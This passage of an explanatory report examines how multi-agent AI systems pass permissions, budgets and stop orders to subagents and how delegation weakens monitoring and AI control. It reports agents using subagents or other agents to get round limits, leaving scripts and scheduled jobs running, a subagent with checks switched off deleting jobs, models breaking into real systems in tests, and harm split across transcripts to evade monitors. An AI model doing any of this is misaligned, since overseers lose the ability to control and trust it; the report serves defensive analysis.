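Cai and colleagues attribute this to missing features rather than to better security. Hermes and Agent Zero start subagents only for single tasks, with instructions written for the role, and have no lasting subagent conversations in which someone could order one subagent to stop another. If the developers add such conversations, they may also introduce the weakness. Cai and colleagues also found that subagents can keep following instructions that the parent agent no longer has.

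OpenClaw describes its subagents as isolated by default, with the parent's conversation passed on only when an agent requests it. The exception is subagents that continue a chat thread, which receive a copy by default. The joke-telling subagent was a lasting session on a chat server, so this exception probably explains how it knew about the popcorn. An ordinary one-task subagent might not have known.

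The researchers repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, including Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all were vulnerable. This supports their view that the framework is at fault, though they don't report how often the attacks worked.

The study only partly answers this report's central question. It examines how far damage can spread once an outsider has taken over one agent, for instance through hostile text in an email. It does not test whether an agent would decide on its own to use a child to get around a limit. In the test of tools, the child had far more access than its job needed, but the parent also had command-line access, so the child did not let it do anything it could not already do itself.

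### A parent may not grant what it does not hold

Cai and colleagues propose a central register of what each agent may do. When a parent starts a child, the register records the child's capabilities and resources, both derived from its role. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, so a cleverly worded message cannot get the system to widen it. Whenever the child requests a tool, the harness checks the entry and refuses anything not in it. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, since a child that turns out to need another tool cannot get one.

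They add a condition that does bear on the loophole: a parent may not grant a capability or resource that it does not itself hold. If φ(a) stands for the resources in the register for parent a, and φ(b) for those of its child b, then:

φ(b) ⊆ φ(a)

The same condition applies when the child spawns its own child. A grandchild's resources are therefore a subset of the child's, which are a subset of the parent's, so no descendant at any depth can use a tool that the first agent lacked.

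For example, a parent agent might be allowed to read and search files and start subagents, but not to edit files. If it finds an error in a configuration file, it might ask for an editor subagent, which normally has tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Step | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's file tools | Read, search | Read, search |
| Tools the editor role allows | Read, search, edit | Read, search, edit |
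| Tools in the register for the child | Read, search, edit | Read, search |
| Child requests the edit | The harness makes the change | The harness refuses |

The harness could also refuse to start the editor. Cai and colleagues do not specify which the harness should do when a role needs more permissions than the parent has. Refusing seems clearer, because a parent with an editor that cannot edit may waste several attempts before finding this out. Either way, the file stays unchanged, whether the parent meant well, had misunderstood its task or was following a hostile instruction.

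The register needs both the granting rule and the role limit. The granting rule alone would let a parent that holds every tool pass all of them to a child that only has to count words. If the role limit were the only rule, a read-only parent could still spawn an editor. Cai and colleagues' formal proof for the register covers only the limits that come from an agent's own role, so the protection against escalation depends on a condition they state in passing.

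The rule that an agent may grant only the permissions it holds can also get in the way of good design. An operator may want a coordinator that plans the work and never touches a file, with subagents that do the editing. Under the rule, the coordinator needs the editing tool too, which gives the most influential agent in the tree more access than its job requires. One solution is to record what an agent may use separately from what it may pass on, so that the operator explicitly allows the coordinator to delegate editing. The benchmark by Xiong and colleagues appears to work this way. A subagent's folders must come from the manager's own list, but the manager cannot open some of those folders directly.

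Cai and colleagues argue from their model that the register would have blocked the disguised program and the order to stop a sibling. For the "popcorn" rule they propose a separate filter, which would give a child only the parts of its parent's memory that suit its role. They don't report testing a working version of either. Their argument for the register is weakest for the Bitcoin subagents. They describe the order to stop a sibling as a product of the agent's reasoning rather than a separate tool call, but propose that the register suspend it anyway. An agent's reasoning has no effect until the harness or the operating system carries something out, so the check can work only if every way of stopping an agent passes through the register, and a subagent with a command line may have ways that don't.

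### An instruction and a missing tool

Instructions do not change what the harness allows, as Anthropic notes of Claude Code. Two example subagents from OpenAI show the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit. One finds the code behind a fault and runs in a read-only sandbox, so the operating system blocks any attempt to change a file. The other reproduces the fault in a browser. It can write to the project, presumably to save screenshots and logs, but is instructed not to edit the application's code. If it misjudges its task, or ignores the instruction because of text on a web page, the sandbox will let it edit the code.

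Leaving out a tool restricts a model even when it controls almost everything else. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes the program that decides what happens from one turn to the next, including when to start further instances. The harness imposes no fixed plan, but it packages functions with possibly dangerous effects, such as writing files, in groups that the user can leave out. The model's program cannot call a function the user has not supplied.

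In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the "allowed tools" setting lists tools that the agent may use without asking. According to Anthropic, tools outside the list still exist, and other settings determine whether the agent may use them. An operator who lists only reading and searching can easily assume, wrongly, that this makes the agent read-only.

The command line causes a similar misunderstanding, because a subagent can use it to write files even without the tools for writing and editing them. One of Anthropic's example subagents, called "no-writes", lacks those tools but keeps the command line. Less obviously, switching on the memory feature automatically gives a subagent the tools for reading, writing and editing files so that it can keep notes, even if its original tool list was read-only.

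Anthropic suggests a finer check for agents that need the command line for only some purposes. In its example, a subagent may query a database but not change it, so a script inspects each command before it runs and blocks any that contain words such as "insert" or "delete". The harness enforces this check regardless of what the model outputs, but the script would miss a command that changes the database without using a listed word. A read-only database account would give stronger protection because the database itself would refuse changes.

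### How current products pass permissions on

In Claude Code, a subagent receives the main conversation's tools, with some exceptions, unless its definition restricts them. By design, the definition can also add tools that the main agent lacks. An operator can connect a subagent, but not the main agent, to an outside server, such as one that controls a web browser. Anthropic recommends this to keep descriptions of rarely used tools out of the main conversation.

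Permission modes determine when an agent must ask the user for permission. If the main conversation is in plan mode, where the agent may explore but not edit, ordinary subagents stay in plan mode whatever their definitions specify. If the main conversation accepts edits automatically, has a second model review actions, or skips permission prompts, its subagents do the same, which Anthropic warns about. In these cases, an operator cannot make a subagent more cautious by setting its mode.

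When the main agent has to ask before editing, a subagent's definition can still allow it to accept edits automatically. The main agent can then delegate a change without the user seeing a request for approval. Since version 2.1.267, a subagent can skip all permission prompts only if the main conversation does too. Anthropic therefore applies something like the rule against granting more permissions than one holds for the most permissive mode, but not for the automatic acceptance of edits.

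A parent agent in Claude Code mostly chooses among existing subagent definitions, which limits what it can grant. But the definitions are ordinary text files, and Claude can write one when a user asks. The harness usually detects a new definition within seconds and uses it for the next subagent. Whoever can write to the definitions folder can therefore influence what future subagents may do, so an operator has to protect it.

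The most reliable control in Claude Code is a deny rule in the session's settings. The harness checks deny rules before any others and applies them to the main conversation and all its subagents in every permission mode, whereas a tool list restricts only one agent. If the operator in the opening example had written a deny rule against editing, the second agent could not have made the change either, provided it was a subagent in the same session. An organisation can also set policy centrally, and Soldani notes that users cannot switch this off, unlike the other controls.

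Codex's sandbox keeps network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. A subagent inherits its parent's sandbox unless the file that defines a custom subagent sets a different one, for example to make it read-only. The file can change the same settings as an ordinary session, so the format doesn't prevent it from loosening them. The user's choices during a session override the file. If the user tightens the sandbox partway through, the next subagent starts with the tighter one, and if the user switches off the safeguards, the next subagent starts without them, even if its file specifies stricter settings.

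When a subagent needs permission for something new, Codex shows the user which subagent made the request. If no user is available, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

So neither company applies the rule in the general form that Cai and colleagues propose. In both companies' systems, a child inherits its parent's access unless someone has written an exception. This is adequate if a trusted person writes the exceptions and remembers that a restricted parent may use them.

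### Whether models grant their subagents too much

When the parent chooses a child's permissions, the result depends on the model's judgement. Xiong and colleagues tested that judgement by measuring how much of the granted access subagents used. For every model, subagents opened less than half of the files they were permitted to open. They used between 67 and 80 per cent of the kinds of tool they were granted for the eleven more capable models, and 22 per cent for the weakest, GLM-4.7-Flash.

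Managers did much better when the rule was simple. The eleven capable models withheld file-changing tools from read-only subagents at least 92 per cent of the time. They seem to apply the rule that a reader should not have an editing tool, but they do not limit a reader to the folders it needs. The extra access brought risk without any visible benefit, since it did not help them complete more tasks.

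Subagents also tried to open files outside their permitted folders, and the harness blocked them. Among the capable managers, the average ranged from 0.48 blocked attempts per subagent under GPT-5.5 to 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. All managers used the same pool of subagent models, so much of the difference must come from the folders and instructions each manager chose. Many of these attempts were probably innocent, such as a subagent looking for a file in the wrong place, but they show that subagents run into their limits in ordinary work.

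The results come from a single run of each model on artificial scenarios, with one fixed set of subagents. They show managers granting access carelessly rather than escalating it, since a manager could pass on only folders from its own list. They give operators a reason not to let the parent alone decide permissions. Even if a harness caps the child's permissions at the parent's level, the parent can still pass on nearly everything it has.

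### Helpers outside the harness

A register can check only the agents it contains and the requests that pass through it. Suppose the read-only parent can send messages, and another team's agent, running under a different account, can edit the file. The parent asks that agent to correct the error. The parent's harness allows the message because its register permits messaging, and the other harness allows the edit because that agent is entitled to edit. Both registers are applied correctly, and the parent still gets the file changed.

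Computer-security researchers call the second agent in such a case a confused deputy, which is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The formal model does not cover this case because Cai and colleagues assume that each subagent has exactly one parent and consider it impractical for another parent to use it. That assumption fits a chat window with its own subagents better than it fits a company where agents from several teams can read the same messages and work on the same files.

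The rule that an agent cannot grant permissions it lacks does not help here, because the parent has granted nothing. The other agent got its permissions from its own operator, perhaps months earlier. To prevent the edit, the other agent's system would have to identify the requesting agent and apply the requester's limits as well as its own. This is feasible within one organisation if every message carries a reliable record of the request's origin. It is much harder with an outside service that can check only whether the account is valid.

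An operator can also cut off an agent's access to helpers. By default, Codex gives commands that run in the sandbox no network access, which stops them from contacting a helper but also blocks ordinary downloads. This restriction does not cover outside tools that the user has connected, so an agent with a connected messaging service could still ask another agent for help.

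## Budgets, running time and stop orders

A parent can pass on a permission without using it up. If it can only read files and its children inherit that limit, a hundred children can still only read files. Token budgets work differently because each agent's use adds to the total. If the parent may use 200,000 tokens and each of its hundred children may use the same, no child has a larger budget than its parent, but the parent and children together can use over 20 million. The rule that a parent may not grant more than it holds therefore limits the permissions of a tree of agents without limiting its total token use.

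### How a budget per agent multiplies

Suppose an operator gives every agent a budget of B tokens, lets each agent start at most b children, and allows d levels of agents below the first. There are b agents on the first level down, b² on the second, and so on. The most that the whole tree can use is:

B × (1 + b + b² + ... + bᵈ)

The table works this out for a budget of 200,000 tokens, four children per agent and five levels.

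| Level | Agents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 204.8 |
| Total | 1,365 | 273.0 |

The lowest level accounts for three quarters of the total, so removing it cuts the maximum to 68.2 million tokens. Keeping that level but allowing each agent three children instead of four cuts the maximum to 72.8 million. Both figures are still more than 300 times one agent's budget.

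Few real trees would come near the maximum, because most tasks don't divide into a thousand parts. But operators set budgets with unusual runs in mind, such as when an agent misreads its task and keeps delegating.

The formula also assumes that b limits how many children an agent starts in total. If b limits only how many run at once, the agent can start a new child whenever one finishes, until its own tokens run out. If writing a task description and reading the answer takes 1,000 tokens, a parent with 200,000 tokens could start up to 200 children. Five levels of such parents would give more than 300 billion agents, so computers would run out long before the token budgets did.

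Agents can also get past separate budgets by pooling them. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, some agents used what remained of other agents' budgets.

### One allowance for the whole tree

A shared budget removes the multiplication. When a parent starts a child, the harness deducts the child's allowance from the parent's. The child can divide its allowance among its own children in the same way, and when an agent finishes, the harness returns whatever it has left to its parent. Starting a child only moves tokens from one agent to another, and a call to the model only turns unspent tokens into spent ones. At every moment, therefore:

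tokens spent + tokens still held by all agents = B

The tree cannot use more than B tokens, whatever its shape. Suppose the first agent has 200,000 tokens, and every agent keeps a fifth of its allowance and divides the rest equally among four children. The allowances on the levels below it are then 40,000, 8,000, 1,600, 320 and 64 tokens. An agent with 64 tokens can barely read its instructions, so the tree stops growing even if the operator has set no maximum depth.

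The harness sends subagents' requests to the model, so it can easily count their tokens against the parent agent's budget. Making impact penalties account for subagents proved much harder.

The harness could instead let all the agents draw on a common pool. This avoids setting aside tokens for a child that doesn't need them, but one runaway child can empty the pool and leave its parent unable to read the other children's results. The agents can also exceed the budget by making calls at the same time. If twenty agents each find 10,000 tokens in the pool and each make a call that uses all of them, together they exceed the budget by 190,000. To prevent this, the harness has to reserve the most tokens a call could use before it starts and return the unused ones afterwards.

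A budget in money is safer than one in tokens when agents use different models. Anthropic says a parent agent in Claude Code can choose a child's model when starting it. A parent running on a cheap model could therefore start children on an expensive one, and a token count would not show the extra cost.

### How operating systems solved the same problem

A process is a running program, and one process can start others. Unix systems have long limited the memory and processor time of each process. A new process inherits its parent's limits, but the system counts each process's use separately. If the limit is one gigabyte of memory, a program that splits into ten processes can use ten gigabytes. Administrators can limit how many processes each user runs, but that limit covers all of the user's programs. One runaway program can therefore prevent the user from starting any others.

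Linux gained control groups in 2008, from work that engineers at Google had begun two years earlier. A control group is a set of processes that share a limit. Linux places each new process in its parent's group and applies the memory limit to the group's total use, so a program cannot get more memory by splitting into ten processes. Groups can include smaller groups, which remain subject to the outer limit, and a process cannot leave its group unless it has permission to manage groups. A later version added a limit on the number of processes in a group, which contains a "fork bomb", a program that does nothing but start copies of itself.

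Control groups also made programs easier to stop. Previously, a background service could start a second process and then exit, leaving the second process with no visible link to the service, so an administrator who stopped the service could easily miss it. Most Linux systems now keep each service in its own group and by default end every process in the group when the service stops.

Token limits are most like limits on memory and on the number of processes. But a process frees its memory when it ends, while used tokens can't be recovered, so a shared token budget has to count the tokens used by agents that have finished. Control groups limit how fast a group uses processor time, not how much it uses over its lifetime.

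An operator can also use control groups directly, by running the harness and all its commands inside one. The group's limits then cover a script that the agent leaves running on the same machine, but not calls to a model on the provider's servers.

### What current products cap

Most products limit the depth of the tree or the number of agents running at once. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five levels, with five active children per agent and eight subagents running overall. If every agent filled its quota of children once, such a tree would contain 3,906 agents. ClickHouse also allows five levels and lets an operator list up to ten subagents for each parent. OpenAI's setup guide for Codex gives a default of one level and six open threads, where each thread is one agent's conversation.

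*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version of Codex from June that adds token budgets. A token budget limits a whole tree of agents only if the harness also counts the tokens used by child agents against the parent's budget.

| Product | Levels below the first agent | Agents at once | Total agents | Spending or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents | No limit | Subagents count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation |
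| Codex | 1 | 6 open threads | None listed | Token budgets; 30 minutes for each spreadsheet subagent |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 8 subagents, with 5 active per parent | None listed | Optional time limit for each subagent |
| ClickHouse | 5 | None listed | 50 different subagents per run | None listed |

Limiting the number of agents that run at once limits how fast a tree of agents uses tokens. If 20 agents each use 5,000 tokens a minute, they use 6 million in an hour and 144 million in a day. The cap limits the total only if the operator also limits how long the whole job may run. A depth limit keeps the highest powers out of the formula, but an agent can still start one child after another. OpenAI warns that Codex's thread cap does not remove the cost risk of deeper nesting. ClickHouse's limit of 50 applies to the number of different subagents, so it doesn't limit how often a parent may call the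 same one.

Claude Code's usage limits come closest to a shared budget, because the main conversation and all its subagents count towards them. But they apply to the user's plan rather than to a particular job, so they do not help an operator who wants one task to stop after spending a few dollars.

The cap of 20 in Claude Code also has exceptions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code does not check the cap when it resumes a finished subagent, which can push the number above 20. A setting called ultracode removes the cap for the session, and agents in automated workflows follow separate limits. The limit of a thousand copies that Soldani reports probably applies to these workflows, since ordinary subagents have no limit on their total number.

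Caps matter more when the model decides how much to delegate. Codex used to start subagents only at the user's explicit request. Vaughan describes a newer "proactive" mode in which it can start them whenever delegation seems useful, although the caps on depth and threads still apply. OpenAI's "Ultra" setting, available to eligible accounts on some models, similarly lets the model delegate on its own initiative, and it uses the most reasoning effort.

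### Time limits

A tree of agents can also run for longer than the time limit on each agent. If each agent may run for 30 minutes and starts a child just before its time runs out, a first agent with five levels of children below it could keep the job going for almost three hours. If the harness gives every child a deadline no later than its parent's, the whole tree finishes within the first agent's 30 minutes.

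A parent agent can safely pass its deadline to its subagents, as it can its permissions, because the same half hour passes for every agent. But a deadline doesn't limit total work, since a hundred agents can do 200 hours of work in two hours. Capping the number of simultaneous agents doesn't limit total work either, and it can make the job take longer. In the earlier example of a 100-row spreadsheet, running six subagents at a time would stretch the job to as much as eight and a half hours and still allow up to 50 hours of agent time. An operator who wants to control both the finishing time and the cost needs a common deadline and a shared budget.

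A limit on one run does little if the agent can start another. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, did this by relaunching itself. Claude Code lets operators limit how many turns (rounds of the agent loop) a subagent takes. When a subagent reaches this limit, the harness marks its answer as partial and returns it to the parent. Anthropic notes that the parent can then resume the subagent with its full history. The limit is a useful checkpoint for the parent to reconsider, but the parent can choose to continue each time.

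### Stopping a tree of agents

Ending a parent does not necessarily end its children. In an interactive Claude Code terminal session, a subagent waits for its children before it finishes. In some automated runs it does not wait, and a child that outlasts its parent reports to the main conversation instead. A background subagent can also leave a command running after its turn ends.

If an operator stops the child agents first, the parent may start replacements. If the operator stops the parent first and the harness loses track of its children, they may keep running unnoticed. A safer procedure is to prevent every agent in the tree from starting others, stop all of them, and then check that none is still running.

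OpenClaw automates much of this. When a user cancels an agent, the harness also cancels all of that agent's descendants. Resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished subagents. If some of them do not stop, OpenClaw reports a failure before clearing the conversation, so the user can inspect the remaining tasks and try again. This is a sensible precaution, because clearing the conversation first could remove the most obvious sign that agents were still running.

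Someone also needs the authority to stop a child whose parent has already finished. Under the termination rule of Cai and colleagues, the main agent is responsible for stopping the children of an agent that finishes early. If the main agent has finished too, a person or the harness has to stop them.

In Claude Code, a parent agent can resume a subagent that it stopped itself, but not one that the user stopped. If the parent messages a subagent that the user stopped and has not restarted, the harness rejects the message and returns a notice that the user cancelled the subagent. This block covers only that subagent, so the parent could still start a new one with the same task. To prevent that, the user has to stop the parent as well or block it from starting subagents.

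None of these commands reliably stops ordinary programs that an agent has left behind. If the harness runs inside a control group, the operator can end every process in the group, including background scripts. But the computer's scheduler will keep starting any scheduled job until someone deletes its entry.

### Instructions that change after a child has started

A child can also keep working on an instruction that the user has withdrawn. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old test records, and the agent starts a child to do it. While the child is working, the user tells the parent to keep the records from March. Unless the parent or the harness passes this on, the child will delete them.

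Cai and colleagues describe this as a difference between two memories. If parent a starts child b at time t₀ and passes on its whole memory, the child begins with a copy of the parent's memory at that moment:

m(b) = m(a) at time t₀

Later changes to the parent's memory, m(a), do not change the child's memory, m(b). The danger is greatest when an outsider has planted a hostile instruction in the parent's memory. An operator may find and remove it there, but children that started earlier still have it. A new safety rule given to the parent also fails to reach those children. Giving a child only part of the parent's memory reduces what can become outdated, but does not keep that part up to date.

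Their argument that subagents keep withdrawn instructions is based on how the frameworks are designed. Their experiment shows a related problem, in which the main agent, rather than a subagent, relied on outdated information. The main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result in a second file. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the first file to "COMPROMISED", but the second file still recorded a successful check.

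As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose a shared log that agents can add to but not delete from. Before acting on a piece of its memory, a child checks whether a later entry in the log withdraws it. If the child's model makes this check, it may still respond wrongly to the result, so they suggest a stronger version in which the harness rejects any change based on outdated information. Even then, someone has to record the withdrawal, and the harness has to identify which actions depend on the withdrawn instruction. Such dependencies are easier to trace to a file with a version number than to a sentence in a conversation.

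Products already have partial remedies. In Claude Code, a parent can send a running subagent a correction, which the subagent treats as part of its task. A user can also open the subagent's transcript and write to it directly. Neither happens automatically, so if a user corrects only the parent, the parent has to pass the correction on.

Permissions can also become outdated. When OpenClaw starts a child, it records the permissions of the person whose message led to the request. According to OpenClaw, the child keeps these for that run even if the operator later changes the person's permissions. Current global and sandbox restrictions still apply, so an operator can use either to withdraw a tool immediately.

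### A conversation that lasted nine days

Agents can run indefinitely without trying to escape a limit. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. In one case study, a researcher who did not own the agents tried to get them to waste resources.

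The researcher made four attempts:

- One agent, Ash, had to check its files until nothing more changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- Ash had to keep writing the time into a file while also watching that file for changes. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- Ash had to discuss recent projects with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
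- Ash and Flux each had to answer whatever the other posted and ask a further question. They continued for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote their report.

The researcher set up the nine-day conversation on purpose, but the agents also did things nobody had asked for. Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash, and the two agents began designing a protocol for working together. The scripts in the second attempt were also Ash's own solution. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

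A typical token budget would not have ended the conversation. The conversation used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day and, in total, less than a third of the 200,000 given to a single agent in the earlier calculation. A deadline would have ended it on the first day. The scripts could have run indefinitely without using any tokens.

These four attempts involved two agents running the same model, Kimi K2.5, so they provide little evidence of how common such behavior is. Shapira and colleagues also report that their agents rarely used scheduled tasks to work independently and usually asked people for instructions, although faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may partly explain this. Still, the case shows that an agent can create a lasting process simply because that seems a convenient way to carry out a request.

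People can misjudge such loops as well. The researchers designed the test after an earlier exchange between agents alarmed the owners so much that they shut Flux down. They later found that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so that exchange had not been an endless loop.

### Computing that someone else pays for

A shared budget counts only the spending that the harness or the provider can attribute to the tree. If an agent asks another team's agent for help, that team's account pays for the work. Someone else also pays if the agent uses a free online service or another person's key. The requesting agent's budget falls only by the few tokens it takes to write the message and read the answer, even if the helper works for hours.

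In the nine-day conversation, a researcher who did not own the agents caused them to spend their owners' resources. If the researcher's employer had placed a limit on the researcher's own account, it would not have counted that spending.

Token budgets also don't limit everything an agent can use up. In a separate test, Shapira and colleagues overloaded an agent's email server by sending a little over ten messages with attachments of about ten megabytes each. Storage, processor time on the user's machine and fees for outside services each need their own limit.

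Within one organisation, the helper's harness can count the helper's work against the budget of the agent that requested it, if the record of origin needed to check permissions also includes that agent's remaining budget. An outside provider has no reason to track budgets for another company's agents. The operator can limit which services an agent reaches and which keys it holds, but once the agent has access to a computer outside the operator's control, the operator's budget no longer limits what that computer does.

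## Monitoring and AI control when the work is spread over many agents

An agent can do harm while staying within its permissions and budget, for example by deleting the wrong records with a tool it is allowed to use. Operators rely on monitoring to catch this. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the agent's transcript and flags anything suspicious for a person to check.

Some monitors act while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one for test environments that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Others read transcripts afterwards, so they don't delay the agent but can't stop its actions. People seldom watch agents live. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did, and talked most about reviewing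 the output afterwards.

### What AI control assumes

People who design ordinary monitoring can assume that an agent means well but sometimes makes mistakes, while those who design AI control plan for the possibility that a model is trying to cause harm. They can do this without believing that the model is hostile, just as a bank can require two people to open its vault without suspecting either of them.

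Developers now plan for this possibility. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers a model that misuses its access inside an organisation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge.

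Under this assumption, an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. Developers also have to test their monitors against someone trying to get past them. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

An experiment in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February uses the usual setup for such tests. The researchers gave agents a second task to carry out alongside the main one, and asked another model to review the agents' actions and flag any agent that was pursuing something else. They measured how detection varied with the relative strength of the two models, and how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor.

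This arrangement assumes that there is one instance to watch, with one transcript that records in order everything it did through its harness. Delegation breaks that assumption. If the parent gives the second task to a child, that task becomes the child's main task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point formally by treating the parent as the user in the child's record. A monitor that compares the child's actions with the child's instructions will find that the child did what it was asked. The parent departed from the human user's wishes when it wrote those instructions, which may take up only a line or two of the parent's transcript.

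### What each record leaves out

The parent's transcript usually contains the child's final message but none of its steps. More information is lost in a longer chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent A that delegates to B, which passes part of the work to C. B monitors C and writes a summary for A, which might give a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. The summary helps A decide whether the work is good enough, but it doesn't show which files C opened. Under the assumptions of AI control, nobody can trust B's account of what C did either, especially if B and C run the same model.

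The parent is badly placed to watch its children more closely. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares the parent to an employer whose staff know more about their own work than the employer does. Checking a child's work becomes impractical once it takes longer than the task. The parent also can't fit every child's work into its own context window, and it delegated partly to save space there. A monitor for the whole tree therefore has to be separate from the agents in it.

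A child's transcript has the opposite fault, since it shows one part of the job in detail but not the rest. Suppose a company doesn't want its customers' addresses to leave its systems. One child copies the addresses into a spreadsheet for a mailing, and another sends the spreadsheet to an outside printing firm. The first transcript shows no outside contact, and the second shows a routine attachment that the child may never have opened. Only someone who reads both will notice that the addresses have left the company, whether the parent planned it or forgot the rule.

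*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* likens a monitor that reads each subagent separately to one that reads a conversation one message at a time. In both cases, each piece can look harmless even when the whole does not.

### Twenty-one records for one task

Suppose a company's reviewers can read 100 transcripts a day. If the company's agents carry out 100 tasks a day, with one agent per task, the reviewers can read everything. If each of those agents starts 20 children, each task produces 21 transcripts, or 2,100 a day in total, and the reviewers can read 4.8 per cent of them. If each child also starts four children of its own, there are 10,100 transcripts a day and the reviewers can read 1 per cent.

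The reviewers could spend their time reading 100 transcripts chosen at random, or they could pick four tasks and read all 84 transcripts from those tasks. The table gives the chance that they see the evidence of a problem in one particular task, assuming each agent has 20 children.

| Evidence the reviewers need | 100 transcripts at random | Four whole trees |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the task's 21 transcripts | 64% | 4% |
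| One particular transcript | 4.8% | 4% |
| Two particular transcripts | 0.2% | 4% |

Reading transcripts at random works well if the whole tree is behaving oddly, because each extra child agent gives the reader another chance to notice. It is almost useless if the problem shows only when someone compares two transcripts, as with the customers' addresses. A company that samples transcripts should therefore sometimes pick a whole tree and read its transcripts together.

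The calculation counts transcripts regardless of their length. If twenty subagents split up one long job, each may leave a short transcript, so the amount reviewers have to read could grow by a factor of much less than 21. They would still have to work out how the pieces fit together, which they could see directly in a single transcript.

Reviewers also get worse at the job as their workload grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how people who approve too many requests start to trust the automated output and eventually approve by reflex. It recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, which would make human attention another budget shared by every agent in the tree. When the queue exceeds that load, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.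 The report also suggests planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

Models can read far more than people can, so developers use them for the first review. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, then GPT-5.4 Thinking. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor received the agent's full conversation, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

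Many people's first worry about this arrangement is that a model may not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI employee who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, checked each record.

This is very good coverage of individual conversations, and it has caught some agents calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions. But a monitor can read a parent agent's conversation and a child agent's conversation without reading them together. More can also happen during the half-hour in a large tree, since 20 child agents can do ten hours of work between them in that time. The gap in coverage is uneven too, because an untracked subagent is more likely in an unusual local setup than in most other places.

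Anthropic's coverage was more uneven last summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's summary of the company's report, lists the sampling rates. One monitor covered all the extended reasoning from common agent harnesses, but not the prompts that led to it. Another included prompts as well, but covered only 25 per cent of the important tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02 per cent of the rest. Another automated stage removed false alarms and left about 50 cases a week for people to read. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

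The same summary describes a case in which all of an agent's subagents went unmonitored because the agent itself was unmonitored. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the subagents only because of the deletion. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to avoid monitoring, but a careless setup had the same effect.

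Transcripts that nobody monitored at the time can still be useful if the developer keeps them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which in August led Anthropic to a fourth incident from seven months earlier. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken one person reading 100 a day about 250 years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

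A search of parent transcripts alone could have missed a subagent that went online, so including the subagent logs matters. This search could succeed without linking subagents to their parents, because a web address appears in the record of whichever agent used it. Finding harm that several agents had divided among themselves would require those links.

Critics have asked why Anthropic had to search at all. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for about three months and argues that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the company's claim that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned. Anthropic concedes that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts,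 after the fact. All four incidents involved a single instance working alone, so the monitoring failed even without delegation, on the easier problem of one agent with one transcript.

### Giving the monitor the whole tree

Merging the transcripts of several agents can reveal a pattern that the separate transcripts hide. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines the agents' joint record as all their transcripts merged in chronological order. Each message between two agents appears twice, once where the sender wrote it and once where the receiver read it. A monitor can then read the merged record much as it would read one long transcript. If a message has only one copy, or two that differ, a record is missing or altered.

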